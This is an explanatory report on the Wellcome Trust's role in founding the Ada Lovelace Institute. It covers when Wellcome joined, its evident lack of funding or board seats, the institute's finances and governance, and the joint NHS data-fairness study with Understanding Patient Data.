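# The Wellcome Trust's role in founding the Ada Lovelace Institute

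## How and why was the institute founded, and when did Wellcome join?

The Ada Lovelace Institute is a British research institute that studies how data and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people and society. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, launched it in March 2018 with £5 million of its own money and named eight other organisations as partners, including the Wellcome Trust (Wellcome), a London charitable foundation that funds health research from its endowment. The institute is legally part of the Nuffield Foundation and is named after the nineteenth-century mathematician who was among the first to write about what a computing machine could do.

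William Morris, Lord Nuffield, the founder of Morris Motors, created the Nuffield Foundation in 1943. It funds research on education, welfare and justice, and in 2017 it expected to spend at least £70 million over five years. In November 2016, Wellcome planned to invest up to £5 billion over five years in biomedical research and the medical humanities, according to its evidence in the Royal Society's *Submissions to our Call for Evidence*.

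The Royal Society, also a partner, is the UK's national academy of sciences, and the British Academy is its counterpart for the humanities and social sciences. The Royal Statistical Society is the professional body for statisticians and data analysts, with around 8,000 members. The Alan Turing Institute is the national institute for data science and AI, and techUK is the trade association for technology companies. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, took part through its Governance & Citizen Engagement Initiative; by November 2018, Luminate had replaced it on the list of partners. The eighth partner was the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which the Nuffield Foundation founded in 1991 to advise on ethical questions in biology and medicine. Wellcome co-funded the council.

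### Calls for a data ethics body, 2015 to 2017

Two of the institute's later partners asked for something like it before Parliament did. In February 2015 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published a report on biological and health data that recommended independent deliberation and the publication of advice on how major data initiatives should use data. The Royal Statistical Society held a workshop on the ethics of big data that autumn. It then suggested a national council for data ethics to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, as it later told a House of Lords committee (Royal Statistical Society, 2017).

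The MPs took up the suggestion. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The big data dilemma* (2016), published on 12 February, urged the government to establish a Council of Data Ethics to deal with the conflicts between privacy, anonymisation, security and public benefit. Health records were one of its examples. The government had delayed care.data, a scheme to bring NHS patients' records together, and the committee warned that ministers could not risk a second failure. The government accepted the recommendation that April. Robertson (2016), in *Cabinet Office backs calls for clearer ethics framework on big data*, reported that the new council would probably sit within the Alan Turing Institute. A year later, the Conservative Party's election manifesto promised a Commission on the Use and Ethics of Data, which reopened the question of who should do the job.

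On 29 June 2017, the Royal Society and the British Academy published a joint report on data governance. They had concluded that the existing framework could not keep pace with the technology. They wanted a new, independent body to act as a steward, watching over all the rules and regulators together, according to the Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017). *Data Management and Use* (2017), by the law firm Bristows, highlights the functions that the academies thought good governance required: anticipating and monitoring change, building good practice and setting standards, and clarifying, enforcing and remedying.

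The academies held a seminar that October on what such a steward should do first, and the discussion explains why they thought existing regulation fell short. Data protection law covers personal data, so it stops applying once the data is anonymised, even if what remains can still affect people. No body coordinated the regulators' work, either. According to the British Academy and Royal Society's *Data management and use*, participants also saw a gap in foresight and mentioned a Nuffield Foundation proposal as a way to fill it.

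### The Convention on Data Ethics

That proposal dated from the same day as the academies' report. The Nuffield Foundation's new five-year strategy described plans for an independent Convention on Data Ethics, to launch in 2018. Academics, policymakers and people from the public and private sectors would use it to identify problems, deliberate on them and propose research. The foundation wrote that it was considering how to complement any formal stewardship body, and it did not present the Convention as the steward that the academies wanted.

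The government soon set up its own formal body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which the Chancellor announced in the Budget on 22 November 2017. Its role was to advise ministers, regulators and industry. The UK government's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018) describes the centre's purpose as helping society keep pace with data-driven technology and supporting ethical and innovative uses of it.

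Ottoline Leyser, who had co-chaired the academies' work, thought the country needed both the Centre and the Convention. In a letter a week later to the chair of the Lords Science and Technology Committee, Leyser (2017) welcomed the Centre as a reflection of the academies' recommendations. She expected it to concentrate on near-term issues close to the work of government, such as advice on legislation, while the Convention could take a long-term view of fundamental questions.

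Tim Gardam, the Nuffield Foundation's chief executive, gave a fuller account at a techUK conference that December. In *Social well-being and data ethics*, Gardam (2017) divided the field into three spheres. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, was responsible for regulation, and the new Centre was responsible for wider oversight. He argued that these two bodies could not cover the whole field, and that they should not because they were part of government. He wanted a third sphere, independent of government, where people with different interests could stand back and think about the future.

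The Convention would consider lawful uses of data and AI that might do widespread harm or good, unsettle norms such as consent and privacy, or give people different rights online and offline. A regulator largely could not do this work because its powers depend on the law. Gardam imagined 12 to 15 members, each sitting as an individual rather than representing an organisation, with a staff of about ten and working parties on particular problems. Omidyar Network had suggested that the Convention might also train data ethicists, whom companies and governments lacked.

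Gardam took the Nuffield Council on Bioethics as his model. He attributed its influence partly to its independence and partly to its lack of formal powers. Its founders had hoped that ethical discussion could "anticipate the application of new techniques rather than follow after public disquiet". Gardam admitted that the analogy had limits. Medical research reaches the public slowly, through universities and companies long used to ethical scrutiny, whereas a digital product can go from idea to mass use almost at once, and far more people can launch one. This difference is a serious problem for the design he was proposing, because a forum that deliberates before it advises is less suited to fast-moving technology.

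### The launch and the case for the institute

The Convention had become the Ada Lovelace Institute by the end of March 2018. The launch is usually dated 28 March, but it may have been a day earlier, because techUK's statement welcoming the news is dated 28 March and refers to an announcement "yesterday" (techUK, 2018). The Nuffield Foundation tasked the institute with bringing different voices together on the ethics of data and AI, building evidence on how these technologies affect society and the groups within it, and promoting practices that deserve public trust.

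Dame Colette Bowe, a Nuffield trustee, made the main argument in the announcement, saying that the public often got to scrutinise data and automated technology only when something "goes wrong". She could point to two recent examples: the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had been accused of misusing Facebook data, and a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian for the first time. The institute would ensure that the necessary conversations took place before a critical incident, and would aim to develop codes of behaviour for new uses of data and AI.

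These cases illustrate the argument, but they did not prompt the founding. Both made the news that same month, nine months after the foundation had published its plan for the Convention. A generation earlier, the founders of the bioethics council had already made Bowe's point about scrutiny coming too late.

The foundation also said the institute would complement regulators and the government's Centre. Its research would provide longer-term thinking on matters of immediate public concern, and it would encourage companies to consider their effect on society as well as their compliance with the law. The partners who commented at the time each connected the institute to their own priorities. Julie Maxton of the Royal Society recalled the academies' call for stewardship. Antony Walker of techUK said digital ethics complemented regulation and could support innovation. In the Royal Statistical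 Society's *RSS helps launch Ada Lovelace Institute for data ethics*, Hetan Shah said his society had long asked for an independent council and had worked with the foundation "from the very outset".

Descriptions of these organisations' role changed over time. At the launch the foundation called them "contributing partners", and Computer Weekly's *£5m Ada Lovelace Institute launched to look into data ethics* gave them a modest role, reporting that the foundation had consulted them beforehand. In September 2018, when Sir Alan Wilson of the Turing Institute became the first executive chair, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2018) wrote that the foundation had established it "in partnership with" the eight. Two months later, the institute's prospectus, *Ensuring data and AI work for people and society* (2018), called them "founding partners". Gardam (2019), in *Data science and the case for ethical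 responsibility*, went further and wrote that the foundation had established the institute with Wellcome and the others. The institute's *Our funders* uses "in collaboration with". Readers who see only the later phrases could easily take Wellcome for an equal co-founder, which the wording at the launch does not support.

### When Wellcome joined

When the Nuffield Foundation announced the Convention in June 2017, it named four partners (the two academies, the Turing Institute and the Royal Statistical Society), but not Wellcome. It also said it hoped to work with "other potential funders and stakeholders", which may already have included Wellcome. The first document known to name Wellcome is the Nuffield Foundation's *Response to the 2017 budget announcement on Centre for Data Ethics* (2017), from 22 November. In it, the foundation wrote that it "has been working closely with" seven organisations,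 including Wellcome, so the work had begun before that day.

Two documents from the months between omit Wellcome, but neither is strong evidence that it had not yet joined. On 10 July the minister Lord Ashton of Hyde told the House of Lords that the government supported the Convention and would contribute to it. In the extract in Parallel Parliament's *Data Ethics Commission* (2017), he listed the same four partners. The Royal Statistical Society gave the same list in September. Lord Ashton's sentence follows the foundation's June notice almost word for word, and the Society cited that notice as its source, so both could have been repeating an old list while the group grew.

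The launch announcement is better evidence. In it, the Nuffield Foundation said it had convened the partnership "over the past six months", which suggests a start in late September 2017. The original four had joined by June, so that date cannot apply to them, but it fits the enlarged group much better. Omidyar Network and techUK also first appear beside Wellcome in the November response, as they would if the foundation had expanded the group in a single round that autumn.

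Wellcome first appeared as a named partner between 29 June and 22 November 2017, most likely between late September and the Budget. The record of the academies' October seminar doesn't narrow this range. Its introduction lists Wellcome as a partner, but the British Academy and Royal Society wrote that introduction after the Budget, and the list matches the one in the foundation's response of 22 November. Leyser's letter of 29 November gives the same seven names in the same order. The introduction and the letter therefore repeat an existing statement and don't help date Wellcome's involvement.

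Wellcome's place as a partner was settled by December. The institute's transcript of Gardam's speech lists all eight partners. The foundation's own version, *Tim Gardam's speech to TechUK Digital Ethics Summit*, ends its list with "the Wellcome Trust and others" and leaves out the bioethics council.

### Wellcome's reasons

Wellcome's reasons for joining are harder to establish than the date. The foundation gathered comments for the launch announcement from its own trustee, the Turing Institute, techUK and the Royal Society, but Wellcome did not contribute one, and no separate statement of its reasons is known. The closest available source is the evidence on data governance that Wellcome sent to the two academies on 4 November 2016, almost eight months before the Convention became public. Wellcome wrote it before it faced the decision to join, so it cannot explain that decision, but it records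 what Wellcome wanted from data governance at the time.

Wellcome's concern started from the research it funded, much of which linked health data to other kinds, such as information on housing or income. In its evidence to the Royal Society, Wellcome complained that data sat in silos, and that each academic discipline and government department had its own rules and vocabulary for access. When researchers linked data across them, it was not always clear who was responsible for the result, and the risk of identifying individuals rose. Wellcome thought the government had missed a chance to bring order when it excluded health data from the administrative data covered by the Digital Economy Bill.

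Wellcome also doubted that the usual safeguard of either obtaining a patient's consent or anonymising the data still worked. Patients cannot give informed consent to uses that nobody has yet thought of, and new techniques can identify individuals in data that once seemed anonymous. Wellcome preferred to let people delegate later decisions to an independent committee, which would judge each request for data on its merits, though it wanted more work on the limits of this approach.

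Wellcome also considered public trust low after care.data. Many people disliked the idea of companies using health data, yet drug development and genomic sequencing depended on partnerships with industry. Wellcome believed trustworthy governance and open public discussion could win support for new technology, and cited mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that uses a third person's DNA, as a case where they had helped.

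Wellcome asked for a simpler legal framework, oversight that was flexible but coherent across sectors, and an Information Commissioner with more power and money. It did not ask for a new national body, but it recommended several arrangements from health research as possible models, and two of them resemble the later Convention. The Expert Advisory Group on Data Access, which Wellcome and three other research funders had set up in 2012, gave all four independent advice. The Ethics and Governance Council of UK Biobank, a large store of health data and samples, had no formal power over the project but could criticise it in public. Wellcome acknowledged the weakness of such bodies, noting that the funders sometimes had little incentive to act on the advisory group's recommendations.

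The Convention seems to have suited Wellcome. It was meant to be independent, draw on many disciplines and work across silos, and it followed the example of a bioethics council that Wellcome already helped to fund. Wellcome was also in regular contact with at least one of the original partners. Leyser mentioned that the Royal Society had been working closely with Wellcome on the Data Protection Bill, to keep lawful routes open for research while protecting individuals. Wellcome also had its own interest in AI. The University of Edinburgh lists a contribution to a Wellcome report on the ethical, social and political challenges of AI in health, from April 2018, the month after the launch.

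Dan O'Connor, who seems to have represented Wellcome, fits this pattern too. In the prospectus, Wilson thanked him among the colleagues from the partner organisations who had formed an initial advisory board. Wilson gave no affiliations, but Oxford Talks lists a Dr Dan O'Connor, who spoke on bioethics and the humanities in November 2017, as Wellcome's Head of Humanities and Social Science. If this is the same man, as is very likely, Wellcome sent someone from the ethical and historical side of its work.

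A more self-interested motive is also possible. Wellcome had told the academies that governance should not "create unnecessary obstacles" to innovation in the public interest, and a research funder with that concern has good reason to take part in designing a new ethics body. The 2016 evidence supports either motive, and Wellcome may well have had both.

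## What money and oversight did Wellcome provide?

The Nuffield Foundation paid to set up the institute, employs its staff and has the final say over how it runs. No known document shows Wellcome giving the institute money or holding a seat on its governing board. The institute received no outside grants in 2018, its founding year. The evidence that Wellcome gave no money is weaker for later years, because the foundation doesn't name the institute's donors in its accounts.

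### Nuffield's commitment

The first £5 million came from the Nuffield Foundation's Strategic Fund, a £20 million pot for large, long-term projects. According to the foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2018* (2018), it had set that money aside in 2016, a year before it announced the Convention on Data Ethics and named the first partners. It planned to spend the £5 million over five years. The foundation could therefore afford to start the institute without contributions from Wellcome or anyone else.

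The institute uses both restricted funds, which can be spent only on the purpose the donor chose, and designated funds, which are unrestricted money that trustees have earmarked for a particular purpose. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements* (2025), the designated money is Nuffield's own commitment and the restricted money comes from outside, so the split shows roughly how much other organisations paid for.

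The table gives the institute's spending in five of its first eight years. The 2019 figures come from the Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report 2019* (2019), the 2020 figures from the foundation's accounts for that year, and the 2024 and 2025 figures from the 2025 report.

| Year | Total spending | From unrestricted funds (almost all Nuffield's) | From restricted funds (outside donors) |
|---|---|---|---|
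| 2018 | £349,000 | £349,000 | none |
| 2019 | £930,000 | £780,000 | £150,000 |
| 2020 | £1,463,000 | £1,318,000 | £145,000 |
| 2024 | £3,234,000 | £1,617,000 | £1,617,000 |
| 2025 | £2,868,000 | £2,172,000 | £696,000 |

The institute spent £349,000 in 2018. Of that, £106,000 was its share of the foundation's overheads and £75,000 was a grant to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, for a survey of the main ethical issues in the field. By 2024 the institute was spending nine times as much, and outside donors covered half of that spending.

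Nuffield has nevertheless put in far more than it first promised. Unrestricted spending in these five years alone comes to £6.2 million, and the three missing years would add to that. The 2025 accounts describe the designated funding as covering the period to 2029, 11 years after the launch, but the fund fell from £2.5 million to £1.26 million during 2025, even though the foundation added £876,000 for support costs. At that rate the balance would last about another year, so the foundation presumably expects to top it up.

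The 2025 report is also inconsistent. The Nuffield Foundation's financial review lists higher spending on the institute and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, along with more third-party funding, but the report's tables show the institute's spending falling by 11% and outside grants falling for both bodies. The tables are more reliable because they itemise the sums and agree with one another.

### Grants from outside

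The institute received its first outside grant income, £150,000, in 2019. This income was £1.863 million in 2024 and fell 80% to £376,000 in 2025. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that funders left. A charity records a grant once it is entitled to the money, so an award for several years of work can appear largely in one year's income. The institute carried £604,000 of restricted money into 2025 and had £241,000 left at the end of the year.

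The best guide to who gave this money is the Ada Lovelace Institute's undated page about its funders. The institute names the Nuffield Foundation as its funder there and thanks Luminate, the Arts and Humanities Research Council (a public research funder) and the Health Foundation (a charity) for additional money. Wellcome appears on the page only in the list of organisations that collaborated in setting up the institute.

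Luminate was a founding partner that also gave money, and the institute thanked it separately for the money. If Wellcome had made a grant by the time the institute wrote the page, the institute would probably have thanked it for that too. The page is a thank-you note and may be incomplete, but it shows that the institute distinguished partnership from funding.

### Did Wellcome pay anything?

Wellcome almost certainly gave no money towards founding the Ada Lovelace Institute. The Nuffield Foundation doesn't raise funds, but it accepts contributions from partners towards its work and records them as voluntary income. In 2018 that income consisted of grants for the bioethics council and for Nuffield Research Placements, a scheme for school students. The foundation recorded nothing for the institute that year, and its 2017 figures include nothing for the Convention. A cash contribution from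 Wellcome to either would have belonged under voluntary income.

Wellcome could have funded the institute from 2019 onwards, since the accounts don't show who gave the £150,000 or the later grants, but they make it unlikely that Wellcome was a regular funder. In its notes on the 2025 accounts, the Nuffield Foundation names Wellcome as a funder of the bioethics council and the Department for Education as the funder of a language programme for young children. For the institute, it mentions only "restricted external funding".

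The Nuffield Foundation's *Annual report and financial statements 2024* (2024) calls the foundation the "founder and co-funder" of the institute. This is accurate, since the institute had outside funders in 2024, but it doesn't show that Wellcome or the other founding partners were among them. The report uses the same words for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, a research body on the family courts that the foundation also hosts, even though the observatory received no outside grants that year.

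These findings come from Nuffield's accounts for 2018 to 2020, 2024 and 2025, and from the funder page. They do not cover the accounts for 2021 to 2023 or Wellcome's own published grant data, and a payment from Wellcome could appear in either. Restricted spending rose from £145,000 in 2020 to more than £1.6 million in 2024, so several new grants may have begun in the missing years.

Even full accounts would not show some kinds of help. Wellcome could have lent staff time, as it probably did when Dan O'Connor joined the initial advisory board. It could also have paid a contractor directly for a joint project. In 2019 the institute worked with Understanding Patient Data, a programme then based at Wellcome, and any money the programme spent on its share of the work would not have appeared in Nuffield's accounts. That spending might not appear in grant data either, because a funder can pay for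 its own programme without making a grant.

### How Wellcome funds the bioethics council

Wellcome's support for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics is much easier to document. Like the institute, the council is legally a body within the Nuffield Foundation, and the same accounts cover both. The foundation says the council is "jointly and equally funded" by Nuffield, Wellcome and the Medical Research Council, the public funder of medical research. It repeats this in a footnote to the council's headline spending figure for 2025, but the institute's figure, just above it, has no such note.

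The council's finances are consistent with three funders paying equal shares, which would mean the two outside funders covered about two-thirds of the cost. In 2018 the council spent £1.135 million and received £740,000 in grants, or 65%. The Nuffield Foundation reported that in 2019 the council spent £1.159 million and received £751,000, also 65%. Wellcome's half of those grants would have been around £370,000 a year, though this is approximate because the council sometimes receives money from other organisations too. That amount is more than the institute spent in all of 2018.

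Joint funding also affects how the council works. Its governing board must make sure that spending follows the terms of the funding grant, and the foundation sets money aside for its commitments to the council's other funders. The accounts show no such arrangements for the institute. If Wellcome had agreed to share the institute's running costs, the foundation would very probably have recorded it, since it did so for the council in the same accounts.

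### Who controls the institute

The foundation calls the institute "semi-autonomous". The institute has its own board and terms of reference, but it is not a separate charity or company, and the foundation employs everyone who works there. The institute had an average of 26 staff in 2025, out of 96 across the foundation. Its director sits on the foundation's Leadership Team, which is responsible for planning and major decisions.

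The Nuffield Foundation gives the institute's board the task of guiding the institute's thinking, protecting its values and independence, and overseeing its work, finances and risks "within frameworks set by the Trustees". Board members have no formal fiduciary duties, so they do not have a trustee's legal responsibility for the charity and its money. The foundation's own trustees, who meet five times a year, hold that responsibility and answer for everything the foundation does.

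The foundation also made the important early appointments. It chose Sir Alan Wilson as executive chair and then, in May 2019, appointed Carly Kind as the first director. Kind was a human rights lawyer who had been legal director of the campaign group Privacy International. No known published rule gave the partner organisations seats on the board, a vote on its members or a veto over the institute's work. A partner that wanted to influence the institute would have had to rely on advice, joint projects or the people it knew there.

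### Chairs and board members

The board's two most senior members both worked for founding partners. Wilson was director of special projects at the Alan Turing Institute. His deputy, Hetan Shah, had led the Royal Statistical Society when it helped to launch the Ada Lovelace Institute, and by the time the foundation published its 2019 report he was chief executive of the British Academy, another founding partner.

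The rest of the board was more varied. The Nuffield Foundation listed ten members in its 2019 report:

- Sir Alan Wilson (chair), Alan Turing Institute
- Hetan Shah (deputy chair), British Academy
- Azeem Azhar, technology entrepreneur and investor
- Francine Bennett, data scientist
- Rocio Concha Galguera, chief economist at the consumer group Which?
- Alix Dunn, social entrepreneur
- Helen Margetts, professor at the Oxford Internet Institute
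- Huw Price, professor of philosophy
- John Thornhill, innovation editor of the *Financial Times*
- Chris Todd, chief superintendent at West Midlands Police

According to these descriptions, none of them held a post at Wellcome. The foundation wrote that it had found five of the ten through open recruitment, which Wilson oversaw. It counted Azhar among those five, although it had already named him as a board member in its report for 2018.

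Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist, had become chair by May 2021, when the Nuffield Foundation's trustees approved the 2020 accounts. The 2025 report, which the trustees approved in May 2026, lists Dame Julie Maxton as chair of the board. She too had a link to a founding partner, having spoken for the Royal Society when the foundation launched the institute.

The board that Maxton chaired had kept several of its early members. Bennett, Concha Galguera and Thornhill were still serving, while Dunn and Todd left during 2025. The other members were Shakir Mohamed, Ali Shah and Shannon Vallor. The foundation's list does not give employers, so it does not show whether any of them had worked for Wellcome. It does not include O'Connor, the only person linked to both organisations in earlier documents.

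The same report also names a Dan O'Connor as a member of the bioethics council's governing board until 2025. If he is the man from Wellcome, he had a formal role at the council, which Wellcome helped to fund, but only an advisory one at the institute. However, the match is based only on the name, and the man from Wellcome may have changed jobs since 2018.

Gardam had wanted the Convention's members to sit as individuals, and the institute's board seems to have followed that plan. Most of the eight partners had no employee on the board in 2019, so the lack of a Wellcome member doesn't suggest that Wellcome and the institute had fallen out.

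### How independent is the institute?

The Ada Lovelace Institute says its partners and funders support its independence from government, universities and the private sector. This is an odd claim because techUK represents the private sector, the Turing Institute has close ties to universities, and the Arts and Humanities Research Council spends public money. A critic could reasonably ask whether the institute would be willing to criticise its partners or their members when its chair and deputy chair are drawn from among them.

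The institute's funding removes much of the reason for that worry. It did not depend on the partners to get started, and in 2025 Nuffield's designated fund still paid for about three-quarters of its spending. Nuffield's own money comes mainly from its endowment, so neither companies nor ministers could close the institute by withdrawing a grant. The institute was also willing early on to take positions that technology companies might dislike. In September 2019 it called on them to pause the sale and use of facial recognition while the public was consulted.

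Outside donors could still influence what the institute studies, because they choose the purpose of restricted grants. This mattered more in 2024, when such grants paid for half of its work, than in 2018, when there were none. If the annual accounts listed each donor and the size of its grant, readers could judge this influence more easily and see whether Wellcome ever gave money.

The institute is least independent of the Nuffield Foundation. The foundation's trustees could change the board's terms of reference or decide not to renew the designated fund, and the institute could not legally resist because it is not a separate legal entity. In its 2025 report, the foundation described its three centres as working "within the overall framework" of its strategic review. The institute can therefore set its own course only as far as the trustees allow. These records show no comparable Wellcome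 power over the institute.

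## What did Wellcome and the institute do together?

The main documented collaboration between Wellcome and the institute is *Foundations of Fairness* (2020), a study of what the public would consider a fair partnership between the NHS and outside users of its data. Wellcome was connected to the study through Understanding Patient Data, a programme that explains how patient data is used and researches what people think of those uses.

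Wellcome hosted and helped to fund Understanding Patient Data, the institute's partner in the study, but the government also had a stake in it. According to its *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025), the programme began in 2016 as a two-year initiative supported by Wellcome, the government's health department, Public Health England, and the research councils for medicine and for the social sciences. Wellcome hosted it until the end of September 2021.

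### Who did the work and who paid

Understanding Patient Data and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, commissioned the research, and the social research agency Hopkins Van Mil (HVM) carried it out. HVM's *What do people think about 'fair' uses of data* credits the institute and the Office for Life Sciences, a government unit that promotes health research and innovation, with supporting the work. A group of specialists from the NHS, industry, charities, universities and regulators oversaw the project.

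Understanding Patient Data led the research "in association with" the institute, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *New research evidences accountability, transparency and public participation for trusted use* (2020). Reema Patel, who worked at the institute, and Natalie Banner, the head of Understanding Patient Data, introduced the subject to the citizens' juries. The institute also co-wrote the shorter of the two reports, which analysed the results and the policy background, while HVM wrote the full research report.

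Other organisations have since given the institute more credit than that. Connected by Data's *Foundations of Fairness*, an entry in a collection of public engagement projects, lists the study under the institute's name and says the institute carried it out. HVM did the fieldwork, so its account of the roles is more reliable.

The commissioning bodies presumably paid HVM, but no known document shows the cost, how they split it, or what, if anything, the institute contributed. Wellcome probably bore part of the cost indirectly, as one of several funders of Understanding Patient Data. The only known sum is the £250 each juror received for attending throughout, or about £15,000 in total at most. Nothing suggests that any of the money went to the institute.

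### How the study worked

HVM started with three round tables in London, Oxford and Manchester. The 30 participants already belonged to patient involvement groups and knew how complicated NHS data was. They helped choose the themes, tested the questions and made sure the material for the juries was in plain English.

The citizens' juries met in Taunton, Leeds and London in September 2019, each from Friday evening to Sunday. HVM and a recruitment company found jurors on the street and through panels, and screened them so that each jury would reflect the population of England. Understanding Patient Data reports 60 jurors in total and Connected by Data reports 54, which would mean 20 or 18 per jury. The higher figure may be the number recruited and the lower one the number needed.

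The jurors considered patients' records and operational data, which the NHS produces in running its services. They heard why outside organisations wanted the data and what the benefits and risks might be, worked through case studies and questioned expert witnesses. Each jury then wrote recommendations in its own words, and the researchers combined them.

In January 2020 HVM surveyed 2,095 people through an online panel, with questions based on the juries' conclusions and suggestions from the oversight group. The survey showed how widely other people shared the jurors' views, which the juries were too small to show. However, the respondents had not spent a weekend hearing evidence, so their answers are not the considered judgements a jury is meant to produce. The survey was also less likely to pick up concerns the jurors had not raised.

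### What the jurors could not decide

The organisers told the jurors to consider how data partnerships could operate fairly, not whether they should exist, since partnerships already existed. This was a practical choice for a study meant to guide NHS bodies that were already making such agreements, and it left more time for the details.

It also limits what the results can prove, because a juror who objected to any company having NHS data could ask for strict conditions but not recommend ending the practice. The study can't show how many people would have preferred no partnerships at all, or whether good governance would have changed their minds. The institute announced that the public would support outside use only if patients across the UK benefited. The jurors did want those benefits, but nobody had asked them whether to support outside use.

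The choice of speakers may also have influenced the jurors. Speakers from Understanding Patient Data and the institute gave introductions, as did Gary Cook of the Office for Life Sciences in a short film. All three organisations backed the study, and the Office's job included promoting innovation. Wellcome funded research that depended on access to health data, so it too had an interest in partnerships continuing. The expert witnesses and the mixed oversight group offered some protection against bias, and the jurors were quite critical of the NHS's dealings with companies.

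### Findings and recommendations

The survey found that 63% of people did not know the NHS gave third parties access to data. It also found that 82% expected the NHS to publish information about its partnerships, 81% thought the benefits should be distributed across the NHS, and 74% believed the public should be involved in decisions about how NHS data is used.

At least 37% of respondents must have been both unaware of third-party access and in favour of public involvement, since the two groups add up to 137%. So many people were giving a view on something they had only just learned about. It is also easy to agree that "the public" should be involved, and the answer doesn't show how many respondents would give up their own time to do it.

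The jurors' views help explain the numbers. Jurors saw the value of NHS data for research, but they feared that private companies would exploit the health service and that NHS bodies could not negotiate good terms. They wanted better health to come before income and the gains to reach the whole country, so that partnerships did not widen health inequalities. They also felt entitled to a say because the data came from their own contact with the NHS.

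Understanding Patient Data and the institute called on the government to introduce a national strategy for governing NHS data that local organisations could carry out. They wanted the main role to go to a planned National Centre of Expertise within NHSX, the unit then responsible for digital policy in the health service. The centre would give NHS bodies consistent guidance, audit every data partnership and find a lasting way to bring public views into decisions. Wellcome's 2016 evidence had favoured leaving decisions on access to independent committees, and *Foundations of Fairness* went further by asking for members of the public to take part.

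### The briefing in Parliament

The two organisations published the reports on 2 March 2020, just before the pandemic took hold in Britain. Within months the NHS set up new data partnerships, including a Covid-19 data store that involved commercial companies. The fieldwork had ended by then, so the results do not show whether the emergency changed people's minds.

On 29 October 2020, two cross-party groups of MPs and peers, one on data analytics and one on health, held an online briefing about the findings. Policy Connect (2020), which helped to convene it, described the study as the work of "Understanding Patient Data at the Wellcome Trust" in partnership with the institute. Banner presented the results and warned in her slides, *What's next for health data partnerships?* (2020), that rules and partnerships set up in the crisis could have "a long shelf life".

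*Data partnerships and the pandemic* (Harrison, 2020) lists speakers from the government, the Open Data Institute (a non-profit that promotes trustworthy uses of data) and the patient group use MY data, but none from the Ada Lovelace Institute. Chris Carrigan of use MY data said it was quite hard to find out what had been done with data during the pandemic, even for people who wanted to publicise good examples. Simon Madden of NHSX replied to the call for public involvement by describing work already under way, such as the appointment of two patient and public representatives.

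The government's fullest known response came on 16 March 2021, when the health minister Nadine Dorries answered a question that an MP or peer had asked on 1 February about the report's six recommendations for best practice. She wrote that NHSX's new Centre for Improving Data Collaboration was working with Understanding Patient Data to put the findings into practice. The centre would also report each year on the partnerships it had supported, according to the answer in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2021). This was weaker than the audit of every partnership that the report had called for. Dorries did not mention the institute.

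Other people working on health data also referred to the study. When MPs on a Commons committee asked how private companies' use of data could fit with people's wish for public benefit, a witness, Dr Byrne, cited the work of Understanding Patient Data with the institute and NHS England, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

### The 2021 workshop

Understanding Patient Data and the institute worked together again on 13 July 2021, when they held a closed online workshop with the Open Data Institute. NHSX had published a draft data strategy for health and social care the month before and given the public about four weeks to respond. The Ada Lovelace Institute had a more equal role this time, as each of the three organisations opened one of the discussions.

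The workshop took place during a public dispute over NHS Digital's plan, announced in May, to collect data from GP records for planning and research. The number of patients using the national opt-out had doubled since the announcement, to about 5% of those in England. Tom Harrison of Understanding Patient Data argued that long-term support for data sharing depended on giving people choice and control. Participants complained that the draft promised "citizen control" but mentioned neither of the two existing opt-outs, according to Understanding Patient Data's *NHSX Data Strategy for Health and Care Workshop Summary* (2021).

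Patel, speaking for the institute, proposed a continuing cycle of participation, in which the NHS would involve people in decisions and then tell them what had changed as a result. Participants agreed that earlier engagement exercises had often made little difference to decisions. Some thought individual opt-outs were not enough, because research can affect whole groups of people, and asked for collective forms of control.

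Jeni Tennison of the Open Data Institute questioned the assumption that more data is always better. Participants gave the example of a study of millions of GP records, 26% of which had no information on ethnicity. Adding more records with the same gap would not help researchers understand inequalities.

The participants supported much of the draft, including its plans to give patients access to their records. But they wanted NHSX to hold a formal consultation and to be more honest about risks. Two members of Understanding Patient Data's staff wrote the summary, which records themes and so doesn't show how many people held each view.

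### After Understanding Patient Data left Wellcome

Wellcome hosted the programme until April 2023, less than three months after the workshop. The programme then moved to the NHS Confederation, the membership body for healthcare organisations, and Wellcome remained one of the programme's funders. Wellcome and several public bodies agreed a new five-year settlement in April 2025, according to Understanding Patient Data.

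Wellcome and the institute still meet through the programme's steering group, though this is not a joint project. Mavis Machirori, a senior researcher at the institute, sits on the group alongside Emily Jesper-Mir and Rebecca Asher, who share a job at Wellcome and used to work for Understanding Patient Data. The group gives the programme expert advice and helps it meet the terms of its funding.

Wellcome has meanwhile taken on a much larger role in health data. On 7 April 2025 the Prime Minister announced the Health Data Research Service, which is meant to give approved researchers a single secure route to health data from across the country. Wellcome's *National data service will simplify access to health data for research* puts its contribution at £100 million, alongside up to £500 million from the government. Wellcome's £100 million is 20 times what the Nuffield Foundation first committed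 to the institute. The service will be based at the Wellcome Genome Campus in Cambridgeshire, but the data will stay in existing secure systems, where researchers can analyse it without taking copies.

The service addresses the problem of scattered data that Wellcome had described in 2016, and raises the questions that the jurors had discussed. Understanding Patient Data welcomed the announcement, but added that people support such uses when there are clear safeguards, open decisions and visible public involvement. Wellcome helps fund both the programme and the service, but the programme says its views are independent of its funders.

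By December 2026 the service had moved beyond planning. HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) announced £7.2 million for eleven research projects using NHS data. The privacy campaign group medConfidential remained sceptical about the wider field. Its *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argued that researchers were working around patients' choices and pointed out that the new service had funding for only five years. Its sharpest criticism was of Health Data Research UK, a separate organisation with a similar name.

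The institute has no known published response to the service, although it may have commented in a consultation or at an event. It is not known to have run another joint project with Wellcome since 2021, but smaller projects could easily have left few records. The institute worked with a different charity, the Health Foundation, on its research into health inequalities, which began in 2020 (Ada Lovelace Institute, *Access denied?*, 2023).

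## How did the institute's agenda develop after 2018?

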